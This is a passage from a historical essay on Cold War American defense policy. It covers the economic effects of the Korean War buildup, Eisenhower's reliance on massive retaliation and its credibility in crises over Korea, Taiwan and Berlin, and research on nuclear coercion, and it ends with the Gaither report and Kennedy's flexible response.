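The table shows defense spending as a share of national output and the growth of output after inflation. The figures are rounded from official federal series.

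| Year | Defense as a share of output (fiscal year) | Growth of output (calendar year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 5% | 9% |
| 1951 | 7% | 8% |
| 1952 | 13% | 4% |
| 1953 | 14% | 5% |
| 1954 | 13% | −1% |
| 1957 | 10% | 2% |
| 1960 | 9% | 3% |
| 1964 | 8% | 6% |
| 1968 | 9% | 5% |

These figures allow a rough test of the modest version of Keyserling's argument. If output in 1950 is set at 100, defense took 5 and everything else took 95. By 1953 output was about 118. Defense took 14 percent of that, or 16.5, and left a little over 101 for everything else. Growth had covered the full cost of the buildup, but defense absorbed nearly two thirds of the increase. What remained for other purposes grew only slightly faster than the population, so the average American was hardly better off.

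The council also correctly predicted that output would rise by about 25 percent between 1950 and 1955, but defense spending fell in the last two of those years. Output shrank in 1954, when Eisenhower made his deepest cuts and the war orders ended, then grew by about 7 percent in 1955 while defense's share fell again. In the short run the economy depended somewhat on military orders, but it could grow while they were falling.

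Even under Eisenhower's limit, defense took around a tenth of output through the second half of the 1950s, twice the share of 1950, without price controls or serious inflation. In the 1960s the share was mostly between 7 and 9 percent. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki 2025) puts American growth in that decade at roughly 4 percent a year, compared with less than 3 percent in recent years, when defense has taken a much smaller share. Inflation became a lasting problem only in the Vietnam years. This record makes it hard to argue that 8 or 10 percent was more than the economy could bear, though it doesn't show that military spending caused the faster growth.

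### What a dollar of military spending adds

One decade of data is not enough to determine how much of the growth the buildup caused. Simply comparing government spending with output is misleading, because governments often spend more when the economy is weak. Economists can avoid this problem by studying military spending, since the United States usually rearms in response to events abroad that have little to do with its own business cycle.

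Ramey and Zubairy use American data from 1889 to 2015. For each quarter, they estimate how much political and military news changed the expected value of future government spending. They then divide the total gain in output after the news by the total increase in government spending. Most of their estimates of this ratio, called the multiplier, fall between 0.3 and 0.8. If the multiplier is 0.6, an extra $10 billion for defense adds $6 billion to output and leaves $4 billion less for the rest of the economy.

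They also checked whether the multiplier was larger when unemployment was above 6.5 percent, as Keyserling's first step would imply, and found no evidence that it rose above one. Some of their estimates reach 1.5 for periods when interest rates were close to zero, when they exclude the rationing years of the Second World War. They count the months before March 1951 as such a period, but most of the Korean War spending came later. Their brief account of that war also fits a multiplier below one. Unemployment was already low when the war began, and the armed forces grew from 2.3 to 5.5 percent of the labor force. Private spending, which had been rising quickly, slowed.

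These estimates are strong evidence against the bold version of Keyserling's claim, at least over the few years that mattered to a planner in 1950. The buildup made the economy larger, but by less than it cost. The estimates don't bear on the modest version, which requires only that the economy grow for some reason. They are also averages over very different episodes. Conscription, controls and taxes all affected wartime output, and nobody can fully separate their effects from that of the spending.

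The answer may change over longer periods. *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025) applies the same record of military news to 125 years of data, but uses a statistical model in which output can depend on events up to fifteen years earlier. Most such models include only the previous year or so, which is too short to capture the slow spread of new technology.

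| Time since the news of higher military spending | Total output gained per dollar spent |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | $0.62 |
| 3 years | $0.87 |
| 5 years | $0.99 |
| 10 years | $1.51 |
| 15 years | $1.77 |

For the first few years, these results are close to those of Ramey and Zubairy. Private investment, consumption and patents all fall at first as the military takes resources, then recover and rise above where they would have been without the buildup. Antolin-Diaz and Surico trace the later gains to research. Most kinds of government spending return to normal within several years after a buildup, but public spending on research and development stays high, and productivity rises later. When they isolate increases in public research, the long-run effects on output are even larger, including for programs that had little to do with a war.

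If this is right, Keyserling's bold claim is true after about a decade, and for a reason he did not emphasize. The finding gives less support to the buildup he was defending. According to the paper, Korea, unlike the two world wars, brought no large increase in defense research, and most of the money Nitze wanted went to conventional forces. The postwar research programs highlighted in the paper came later, starting with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 and the moon program in 1961.

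The long-run figures are also less certain than the short-run ones. Even 125 years of data contain only eight separate fifteen-year periods, and the margin of error around the last figure in the table is wide. The result holds if any one of the major wars is excluded, or any two of World War I, World War II and the Korean War, but it disappears if all three are excluded.

Ilzetzki surveys this research for European governments that are rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He estimates conservatively that raising defense spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of output would raise Europe's output by 0.9 to 1.5 percent, which implies a multiplier between 0.6 and 1. He adds that a temporary increase in military spending equal to 1 percent of output could raise productivity by a quarter of a percent in the long run, through research and what firms learn by producing in quantity. But the added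 tax revenue rarely covers the cost of a buildup. A government that collected 25 cents of every additional dollar of output would need a multiplier of 4 to recover its spending, far above any of these estimates.

Ilzetzki's advice on financing reveals a difficulty in Keyserling's program. He recommends paying for a buildup mostly with debt, at least at first, because raising taxes would reduce the gain in output and could even turn it into a loss. Keyserling's council wanted taxes because they would hold back private spending and so keep prices down. A government can use a buildup to stimulate the economy or tax enough to keep it from causing inflation, but it is difficult to do both at once. With few idle workers in late 1950, the council was right to worry more about inflation, but taxing to prevent it meant giving up much of the stimulus that was supposed to help pay for the arms.

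Economists still disagree about whether defense spending stimulates the economy. The Kent Clark Center's *The Economics of Rearming* reports a poll that asked whether a large, debt-funded increase in defense spending would measurably raise growth within five years. Sixty percent of European economists agreed or strongly agreed. Only 29 percent of American economists did, and more disagreed. Most respondents were thinking of their own region, so part of the gap reflects differences between the European and American economies.

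### Higher taxes and the fear of a strong state

The history of taxation supports Eisenhower's warning about the slow effects of high spending better than the history of growth does. *Guns and Butter*, by Marzian and Trebesch, identifies 114 military spending booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments financed wartime booms mainly with debt and peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. Marzian and Trebesch's *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (2025) reports that governments seldom cut other programs to make room. The new taxes usually stayed in place. More than a decade after a buildup began, tax revenues were still 20 to 30 percent above their original level and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher, according to a summary of the research from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service.

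The United States after Korea partly fits this pattern. Congress let the excess profits tax expire at the end of 1953, but kept the 52 percent corporate rate for another decade. Voters put up with more than Humphrey had expected, and the economy kept growing. Still, keeping a much larger peacetime military and the taxes to support it changed American life in a way Eisenhower would have recognized, though the change fell well short of the regimentation he feared.

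The political scientist Aaron Friedberg thinks this fear was useful. His book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* argues that Americans' traditional distrust of a strong central government limited how far any administration could mobilize the economy. In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis accepts the argument and says his own history of containment had missed it. Because Washington could not take over production, it had to rely on private companies. New technology then came from firms' own initiatives as well as from official orders, and the Soviet Union, where everything came from the top, could not match it. Gaddis concludes that democracies competed better because they feared centralized power.

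The argument treats the voters' limit as an advantage rather than a handicap, and it fits the finding that research produced most of the long-run gains. But the government paid for much of that research, so the advantage cannot have come from restraint alone. Judging by the spending figures, distrust of the state also seems to have restricted the government's methods more than its budgets. Defense still nearly tripled its share of output in three years and kept twice its 1950 share for the rest of the decade. The effects of distrust are clearer in the quick end of price controls and in how much of the work private firms did. Nobody can know how the United States would have done with heavier mobilization, and the Soviet economy had too many other weaknesses to serve as a clean comparison.

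## Nuclear threats in place of troops, and whether they were believed

Eisenhower cut the Army without reducing the number of countries the United States had promised to defend, and he relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. The threat to answer aggression with nuclear strikes, possibly far from where it occurred, became known as massive retaliation. It required far fewer people than an army able to meet Soviet and Chinese troops wherever they might attack. But the threat could protect a country only if the enemy believed it, whereas troops could hold ground even if the enemy had not expected them to fight.

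### Why the threat cost less

At the end of 1953 the Strategic Air Command had 514 long-range nuclear bombers and almost 160,000 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"* (2003). The Army had nearly ten times as many people that summer. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, spent about $2 billion a year, while the Army spent about $9 billion even after its cuts. Truman had ordered most of the new plants that produced the explosive material, so Eisenhower inherited much of the later growth in the stockpile. The American figures below are declassified official totals, and the Soviet ones are rounded outside estimates.

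| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 430 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 870 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 1,050 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,500 |

The American totals include small weapons for the battlefield and air defense as well as bombs for cities. The United States had roughly ten times as many weapons as the Soviet Union at both the start and the end of the period. But in that time the Soviet Union went from being able to hurt the United States to being able to devastate America's allies and many American cities.

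The larger saving came from using one force to cover many places. The same bombers could threaten Soviet or Chinese cities on behalf of Germany or South Korea, while a division in Germany could not protect South Korea. Once the bombers existed, promising to defend another ally required few additional forces. This helps explain how Eisenhower could join SEATO and sign a treaty with Taiwan while shrinking the Army.

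The Joint Chiefs needed permission to plan on using nuclear weapons before they could make cuts. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Radford explained this to the National Security Council on October 13, 1953, when members complained about the size of the next budget. The chiefs were preparing for conventional and atomic wars, both limited and general. If the council let them assume that the United States would use nuclear weapons at once, they could prepare for only one kind of war, and the added firepower would justify smaller conventional forces. Wilson let them make that assumption three days later. The official history cautions against reading the strategy as an excuse for the budget, despite the timing, because Radford and Twining had military reasons for wanting the same changes.

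Nuclear threats could replace troops only if both enemies and allies believed them. Soviet and Chinese leaders had to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over territory they wanted. Allied governments had to believe it too, without becoming so afraid of nuclear war that they withdrew their help. American bombers needed bases abroad, and the National Security Council paper NSC 162/2 recognized that host countries would accept the danger of hosting them only if they thought the bases made them safer.

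### The dispute over "other munitions"

Under paragraph 39b of NSC 162/2, the government would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" if fighting broke out. The paragraph also instructed officials to obtain advance consent from any ally whose territory the bombers would use, and to keep the policy secret until the National Security Council had considered it further.

The State and Defense departments soon found that they disagreed about the nuclear policy they had adopted. Wilson had already instructed the chiefs on the assumption that nuclear weapons would be used whenever they would bring a military advantage. Smith (1953), *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, contains the State Department's interpretation. Smith accepted that the services should plan on having the weapons and that the Atomic Energy Commission should hand over many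 of them to the military, but he denied that the council had decided to use them in every war. Retaliation would be automatic if the Soviets made an atomic surprise attack. In a limited war, Smith wanted the president to decide case by case, considering whether nuclear weapons would widen the fighting, drive away allies or provoke a Soviet nuclear attack.

This was a sensible rule for starting a nuclear war, but it undermined the basis for the force cuts. If a president refused to use nuclear weapons, the Army would have to fight a conventional war with forces its planners had never thought sufficient.

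Later policy came closer to Smith's view. The President and the Bomb, a website of historical documents, reproduces the March 1956 version, under which the armed forces would use nuclear weapons in general war and in lesser operations "as authorized by the President." Under the same paragraph he could give some authority in advance, and by the end of the decade Eisenhower had approved instructions allowing certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

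In Europe, Eisenhower wanted few restrictions on using nuclear weapons. When Dulles and Radford argued in December 1954 that the United States must be free to decide on its own to use atomic weapons if its forces were threatened, he agreed. According to a White House (1954) record of the meeting, he said that if American troops stayed in Europe, "we must and will retain the freedom" to use the weapons first. Later that month, NATO agreed to plan on using nuclear weapons from the start of a major war, though its governments kept the final decision.

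### Dulles's speech and his clarification

Dulles (1954) gave the first full public account of the strategy in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech in New York on January 12, 1954. He praised Truman's actions in Greece, Berlin and Korea but called them emergency measures imposed by the enemy. He argued that if the United States always met aggression directly and locally, it would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. He said this would cost more than $50 billion a year, which the country could not sustain for long without serious harm. The administration had therefore decided to depend primarily on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing."

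This is almost Gaddis's definition of asymmetrical containment. Dulles compared it to the way people in a town lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because the threat of punishment by the police deters most burglars. The comparison works only while the United States has little to fear from the aggressor, because it could rely less on threats of punishment if the aggressor could devastate it in return.

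Dulles said local defense would always be important, but his critics focused on the word "instantly." Leading Democrats accused him of turning every small conflict into a possible nuclear war. In March he spent much of a press conference explaining himself. Time's *Strategy* quotes him saying, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly," and insisting that the capacity to do so was essential. He also said the United States needed to be able to respond in various ways. Radford added that a nation able to deliver only a massive atomic attack could become "a prisoner of its own military posture."

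The clarified policy was more reasonable than the one in the speech but more expensive, because a government that wants several possible responses needs forces for each. Yet the budgets for fiscal 1955 and 1956 cut the Army and Navy. The official history concludes that these budgets pushed the strategy decisively toward massive retaliation, whatever the administration's spokesmen said about flexibility.

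Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist, thought the reliance on nuclear threats in place of troops was mainly about money. In a March 1954 article, available on the Teaching American History website as *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, he counted at least 15 references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words. He reminded "the money savers" that even an endless Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic one.

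### Why the threat was hard to believe

A terrible punishment can deter even when it is unlikely. Suppose an opponent would gain *G* by seizing a place but lose *L* if the United States retaliated, and he puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. He should hold back if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, if *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). If he would lose 99 times as much as he could gain, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent should stop him.

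The president decides whether to retaliate after the attack has happened. If saving the place is worth *V* and the war would do *C* in damage, he has a reason to carry out the threat only when *V* is greater than *C*. While the Soviet Union could barely reach the United States, *C* was the damage from a distant war. As Soviet forces grew, *C* came to include the loss of American cities, but a small ally was worth no more than before. An opponent can make the same calculation, and for a minor place he may put *p* below even 1 percent. Building larger bombs does not help, because it increases *L* but not the president's willingness to lose American cities.

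Officials answered this by arguing that even a small place was worth more than it seemed. That December, the National Security Council (1954) considered a draft policy stating that any further communist gain might do damage "out of all proportion" to the territory's value. In the terms used above, they were adding the United States' reputation to *V*. This may make a threat more believable, but it also gives the president a reason to fight a nuclear war over a place he would otherwise have let go.

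The council had foreseen this problem, writing in NSC 162/2 that as general war became more devastating, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression." In May 1954 the Joint Chiefs expected both sides to have plenty of nuclear weapons before 1959. They warned, much as NSC-68 had, that Moscow could then take territory a piece at a time.

Morgenthau asked what would happen if the enemy could "retaliate against the retaliation." He also thought that Eisenhower's cuts to local defense forces had made it harder to fight on the spot, as Truman had done in Korea, and so more tempting to drop the bomb.

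William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the most systematic case against relying on nuclear threats in *The Requirements of Deterrence* (1954). He argued that an enemy would judge the United States by its behavior rather than its speeches. The United States had just fought in Korea for three years without using atomic weapons, its allies dreaded nuclear war, and its own public would be reluctant to start one. A communist government might reasonably conclude that the threat was a bluff. If it then attacked, Washington would have to choose between a humiliating retreat and a war that could hurt the United States as much as its enemy. Kaufmann recommended keeping the punishment in proportion to the offense, which for most local attacks meant having conventional forces able to defeat them.

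Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, accepted much of this diagnosis in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), and thought all-out war had become too terrible to threaten over anything short of survival. Unlike Kaufmann, he first proposed that the United States use its technical lead by preparing to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons, under rules that spared cities. This would have kept the savings in manpower, but it would have required two frightened governments to agree on rules while fighting a nuclear war. By 1961 Kissinger had largely given up the idea and was calling for stronger conventional forces.

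Eisenhower's officials came to accept part of the criticism. The December 1954 draft warned that the United States and its allies must never have to choose between ignoring a local attack and responding in a way that their people thought too risky. It called for mobile forces that could punish such attacks without starting a general war, though the budgets left little money for them. By August 1959 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* placed "main, but not sole, reliance" on nuclear weapons. It listed among the country's difficulties a growing uncertainty about whether the United States would use these weapons, and its remedy was to restate that the United States would use them.

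### Korea and Indochina

A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from doing something, while a compellent threat is meant to make him do something, such as leave a territory or accept terms. Scholars generally find compellence harder because the opponent has to change course in public, so the difference affects how to judge these cases.

Dulles's favorite example was Korea. He said in his January speech that the fighting had stopped because the enemy faced the possibility that it would spread "beyond the limits and methods which he had selected." In May 1953 the council had approved plans to widen the war, with atomic weapons, if the armistice talks failed. The same month Dulles told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that if the talks failed the United States would probably fight harder and might extend the area of the conflict. In early June China and North Korea accepted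 most of the American terms on prisoners of war, and both sides signed the armistice on July 27.

Dulles did not mention nuclear weapons to Nehru in New Delhi, and Nehru later denied passing on any message, although Air & Space Forces Magazine treats the conversation as a nuclear warning to China. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) classifies the case as a demand without a nuclear threat, because it finds no convincing evidence for any of the ways Washington supposedly communicated one. The moves toward peace had also begun before the visit. Stalin died on March 5, and within two weeks his successors had decided to end the war. On March 30, seven weeks before Dulles reached New Delhi, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, made the first large concession on prisoners. Fear of a wider war may have hastened the final agreement, but it probably did not start the process that led to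 it.

In Indochina, Dulles threatened China rather than the Vietnamese communists, who were already winning. He warned in September 1953, and again in January 1954, that if Chinese troops openly intervened, the consequences might not be confined to Indochina. They did not intervene, so the threat may have worked. But China also had little reason to send an army, because its weapons and advisers were already helping the communists defeat the French.

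The threat did not prevent that kind of defeat. In March 1954 communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Radford favored an American air strike, and some Pentagon officers thought small atomic bombs would save the position. Eisenhower would not act without the support of Congress and the allies, and Britain refused. The garrison fell on May 7, and in July an international conference left the north of Vietnam under communist rule. Downes and Glaser find no American demand or nuclear threat in this crisis. As the siege was beginning, Morgenthau had written that bombing Moscow or Beijing was no answer to a revolution in Indochina.

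According to the official history, NSC 162/2 had prepared the government for invasions but gave little guidance about communist movements that could win without one. The allies were also a problem, because American hydrogen bomb tests that spring had increased the fear of war abroad. Officials at the Office of Defense Mobilization concluded that other countries were in effect claiming a veto over American nuclear weapons. They told the council that the United States must either reserve the right to use the weapons in crises like Indochina without allied consent or drastically increase spending on conventional forces.

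### The Taiwan Strait

Chiang Kai-shek's forces still held several small islands within sight of the Chinese mainland, and in September 1954 communist guns began shelling one of them, Quemoy. In January 1955 communist troops captured an islet farther north. Later that month Congress authorized Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan and related positions, without saying whether these included Quemoy. In February the U.S. Navy helped Chiang evacuate the Tachen Islands, near the captured islet. In March, Dulles spoke publicly of using nuclear weapons in a war over the Taiwan Strait, and on March 16 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else."

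Zhou offered negotiations on April 23, and the shelling soon stopped. This is better evidence that nuclear threats worked than Korea is, since the warnings were public and explicit and the offer followed within weeks. But there is no good evidence that China was about to invade either Taiwan or Quemoy. It lacked the ships to take Taiwan and had already gained the Tachens. Zhou made his offer at a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, where he was trying to present China as a peaceful neighbor. The threats may also have helped persuade Mao Zedong to build a Chinese atomic bomb, a decision he made in January 1955, after two years of American nuclear warnings and without Washington's knowledge.

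The second crisis began on August 23, 1958, when China resumed bombarding Quemoy heavily enough to cut off its supplies. Eisenhower assembled a fleet with six aircraft carriers, and the United States shipped Chiang howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. American commanders expected to attack Chinese airfields with atomic weapons if the fighting grew, but Eisenhower told them to begin with conventional ones. Zhou offered talks on September 6. In October China suspended the shelling and later announced it would fire only on alternate days.

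Nuclear use remained possible throughout the crisis, but conventional forces did much to defend Quemoy. American warships escorted Chiang's supply vessels most of the way to the island, his pilots used new American missiles to win the air battles, and by late September the blockade was failing. Mao also had a reason to leave Quemoy alone, because he had come to think that the offshore islands tied Taiwan to the mainland and that losing them might push it toward independence. Downes and Glaser classify American policy in both crises as deterrence. It may have succeeded, but a historian would need to know what Mao would have done without the threat to be sure.

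### Berlin

In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their garrisons from West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. If they didn't, he would let the East German government control the roads to the city. Downes and Glaser count this as a Soviet nuclear threat because Khrushchev backed the demand with more than twenty nuclear tests and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany.

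The West could not have defended Berlin with troops, and Eisenhower did not try to. He went ahead with planned cuts in the Army, and in March 1959 he told reporters that the United States was certainly not going to fight a ground war in Europe. If the East Germans blocked the roads, he planned to send a small force to test the blockade, then make Moscow choose whether to risk general war. Khrushchev's deadline passed in May while the foreign ministers were meeting in Geneva. He withdrew the ultimatum after visiting the United States that September, and the Western garrisons stayed in Berlin.

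The outcome counts against the idea that a nuclear power can use its weapons to take what it wants. It also supports Eisenhower's view that the prospect of escalation could protect a place he could not otherwise hold. But Khrushchev had other reasons to stop. He wanted a summit meeting and recognition as an equal, and his visit gave him some of both. He also had not dropped the demand, and he renewed it in 1961.

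### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have tried to answer the question by studying more cases. In a chapter on crisis bargaining, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), *Standoffs*, examine 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one country demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Because some episodes had several challengers, there are 242 pairs of countries, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

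| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| Statistical estimate, all targets | 29% | 41% |
| Statistical estimate, targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann's estimates adjust for conventional strength, the stakes and shows of force, among other things. After these adjustments, the overall difference is no longer statistically significant. They therefore conclude that having nuclear weapons makes no measurable difference to whether a demand succeeds, not that it makes success less likely. Their main explanation is that a country that used nuclear weapons to win a disputed territory or free some hostages would do itself far more harm than good, and its opponents know this.

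Kroenig (2013) reached the opposite conclusion with different data. He argued that the country with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and its opponent is more likely to give way first. He tested this on 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises, drawn from a long-established database of international crises, and found that the country with more weapons was more likely to achieve its goals. He also dismissed Sechser and Fuhrmann's new database as unsound, because some of their results imply that weak countries make more effective threats than strong ones.

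That objection has some force, but Kroenig's data have a worse problem for this purpose. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 percent of the cases in his source contain no coercive threat at all. One is the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo, which counts as an American victory over the Soviet Union although Washington demanded nothing from Moscow. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data have a related weakness. Downes and Glaser find that only 6 of the 50 threats attributed to nuclear-armed countries in those data actually involved nuclear weapons. The other 44 can show whether owning nuclear weapons helps, but not whether threatening to use them does.

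Downes and Glaser looked for every demand since 1945 that a government backed with a nuclear threat, openly or by its actions. They found only ten and judged that three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. The only two from Eisenhower's presidency were Soviet, over Suez in 1956 and Berlin in 1958, and both failed.

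Downes and Glaser also argue that the balance of weapons often cannot predict who will win a crisis. A government that expects to lose usually gives way before the crisis becomes dangerous, so those that stay in tend to be evenly matched in strength and determination. The version of their paper *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* published in *Security Studies* in 2026 makes an exception for threats that take the target by surprise. In those cases the target has not yet considered the other side's arsenal, so a large advantage should matter more. Ten threats are too few to test this with much confidence.

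None of this research tests massive retaliation directly, because all of these studies are about compellence or who wins crises, while Dulles mostly wanted to prevent attacks. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) allows that nuclear weapons may still be effective deterrents. The question has stayed open because successful deterrence leaves no event to count. No communist government openly invaded any country on the council's October 1953 list while Eisenhower was president. That is what Dulles promised, but the council had thought such attacks unlikely.

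### Eisenhower's reasoning and the risk he accepted

Eisenhower rejected the assumption, made by critics like Kaufmann, that a war with the Soviet Union could stay limited if the United States had the forces to fight it that way. In 1956 he told the Army's chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, that it was fatuous to think the two countries would fight to the death without using nuclear weapons. His 1959 policy reflected the same belief. The services were to prepare for local wars, but the policy excluded any war in the North Atlantic area and any war elsewhere that involved sizable American and Soviet forces.

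The historian Campbell Craig, in *Destroying the Village* (1998), argues that Eisenhower used the prospect of general nuclear war to avoid war altogether. In Craig's account, if Eisenhower had paid for the forces to fight a limited war in Europe, his advisers would have had a plan to offer him in each crisis, and a limited war might have escalated into a nuclear one. Without those forces, the next step was always too terrible to take, so both sides had a reason to settle. Eisenhower's conduct fits this account fairly well. He accepted the loss of North Vietnam, pressed Chiang to give up the Tachen Islands, invited Khrushchev to America, and never approved the nuclear strikes that some of his officers proposed.

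This is a better defense than Dulles's speech because it does not require anyone to believe that the United States would destroy Moscow over a small island. But it depends heavily on Eisenhower. He could refuse his generals because he had outranked them all, and he could not know whether the next president would have the same authority or judgment. He also left his successors fewer ways to fight without nuclear weapons. The war plan they inherited, finished in December 1960, could send more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. After an aide described the targeting, Eisenhower said that it frightened the devil out of him.

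The fact that no war came is a poor guide to how much danger Eisenhower ran. If each of the four crises from Indochina to Berlin had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, far more than any president would knowingly accept to save money on infantry, the United States would still have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through all four without one. The nuclear threat was probably believable enough in Western Europe and Japan, where the stakes were very large and American troops would have died in the first attack. But over Quemoy, Eisenhower risked nuclear war for islands he privately thought Chiang would have been wiser to leave.

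## Flexible response, Vietnam and Nixon's reduction of commitments

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The rocket that carried it could probably also carry a warhead to an American city, and many Americans began to suspect that Eisenhower had spent too little on defense. Army leaders and outside experts had been asking for larger forces for years. Kennedy approved much of the expansion they wanted, Johnson sent the new forces to Vietnam, and by 1969 Nixon was looking for ways to reduce the number of forces the country needed.

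### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council commissioned a study of fallout shelters and other civil defense measures. More than ninety people worked on it, at first under H. Rowan Gaither, after whom the report is usually named. They soon widened the study to cover American defense as a whole, and Nitze helped write the report. They presented it on November 7, five weeks after Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the text in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

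The panel estimated that the Soviet economy was a little more than a third as large as the American one but was growing 50 percent faster. The Soviet Union already spent about as much as the United States on arms and heavy industry combined. If Soviet military spending kept rising and American spending stayed flat, the Soviets might be spending twice as much within ten years. The panel expected the danger to become critical in 1959 or early 1960, as Soviet missiles began to threaten American bombers on the ground. It also put the Soviet army at 175 divisions, the same inflated figure Nitze's group had used in 1950.

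Unlike the drafters of NSC-68, the panel put a price on its recommendations.

| Measures | Cost, fiscal 1959–1963 |
| --- | --- |
| Highest value: protecting the bombers, building more missiles sooner, adding forces for limited war | $19 billion |
| Somewhat lower value: fallout shelters, air defense, defense against missiles | $25 billion |

In its most expensive year, the full program would have added almost $12 billion to a defense budget of $38 billion. The panel thought the country could afford this, since the Korean War had taken a larger share of output. But existing taxes would barely have covered the $19 billion program in its first three years. The full program would have required higher taxes, more borrowing, and delays to public works such as highways.

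Eisenhower heard a preview on November 4. The *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Office of the Historian, 1957) records him repeating his 1953 argument that it would be very hard to get Americans to carry a heavy load indefinitely. Someone had recently advised him to call for a short burst of effort, but he thought this would mislead people, because the country would have to carry the load until the Soviet Union changed from within. He did accept that defense spending would have to rise above $38 billion.

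The full council met three days later, and the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (Office of the Historian, 1957) records the discussion. Eisenhower asked whether the panel wanted to bring back economic controls. John McCloy, one of its advisers, doubted that the military measures would need them. Dulles pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was at its most powerful, so military strength alone was not enough. He also thought that the United States would lose its European allies if it built a large shelter program, because they could not build shelters themselves. Eisenhower remarked that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the entire program, whatever it did to their people, but that his government could not.

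Eisenhower approved only a slight increase in spending. He had said at the end of the meeting that it would be interesting to see how long the discussion stayed secret, and the report's main findings appeared in the *Washington Post* about six weeks later. Democrats used the findings to argue that the country faced a "missile gap," and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. His administration later had to admit that the gap had never existed. When the panel reported, the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational long-range missiles. Eisenhower was right to doubt the panel's forecast, but it had little to do with whether the United States had enough soldiers and transport for a small war.

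### Forces for every level of war

Maxwell Taylor, who succeeded Ridgway as the Army's chief of staff, made the case for those soldiers. In *The Uncertain Trumpet*, quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he asked the government to renounce massive retaliation and prepare to respond "anywhere, any time, with weapons and forces appropriate to the situation." Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that he served his full term and retired in July 1959, contrary to many accounts that he resigned in protest before writing the book. He had reason to be frustrated, because when he reorganized the Army's divisions around small nuclear weapons, Eisenhower saw a chance to cut more soldiers.

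Under massive retaliation, the American president had to decide whether to escalate. Taylor's policy, flexible response, was meant to shift that decision to the opponent. If the United States had forces that could stop a small attack without escalating, the opponent would have to choose between giving up and starting a larger war. This would work only if the United States could match the opponent at every level, so it needed guerrilla fighters, infantry, tactical aircraft and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. It also needed transport, because even a much larger army could not garrison every threatened country.

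Kennedy adopted most of this within weeks of taking office. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he said American arms had to be adequate to the country's commitments "without being bound by arbitrary budget ceilings." He wanted to be able to respond to a limited attack without nuclear weapons, but he did not rule them out if conventional forces failed. Only civilian leaders were to decide whether to turn a small war into a large one.

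Kennedy's first requests still favored nuclear forces. A Pentagon review published by the Office of the Historian proposed about $1.1 billion for strategic forces and continental air defense in fiscal 1962 and about $0.8 billion for limited war. The conventional items in his message included $172 million for transport aircraft and $230 million for helicopters, rifles, ammunition and similar equipment. He addressed Congress again on May 25 and warned of guerrillas and assassins who had killed four thousand officials in Vietnam in a year (speech reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). In July, after Khrushchev renewed his demands over Berlin, Kennedy asked for another $3.2 billion and authority to call up reserves.

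The table gives the main changes, mostly from administration statements of 1964 and 1965.

| | About 1961 | About 1964 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense spending | $43 billion (fiscal 1960) | $51 billion (fiscal 1964) |
| People on active duty | 2.48 million | 2.69 million |
| Combat-ready Army divisions | 11 | 16 |
| Air Force tactical fighter squadrons | 55 | 79 |

Johnson (1965), in *Special Message to the Congress on the State of the Nation's Defenses*, added that the country had doubled its airlift capacity and expanded the Special Forces, which were trained for guerrilla war, eightfold. The division count somewhat exaggerates the growth because it excludes three Army divisions that only trained recruits in 1961. With those included, the Army grew from 14 divisions to 16.

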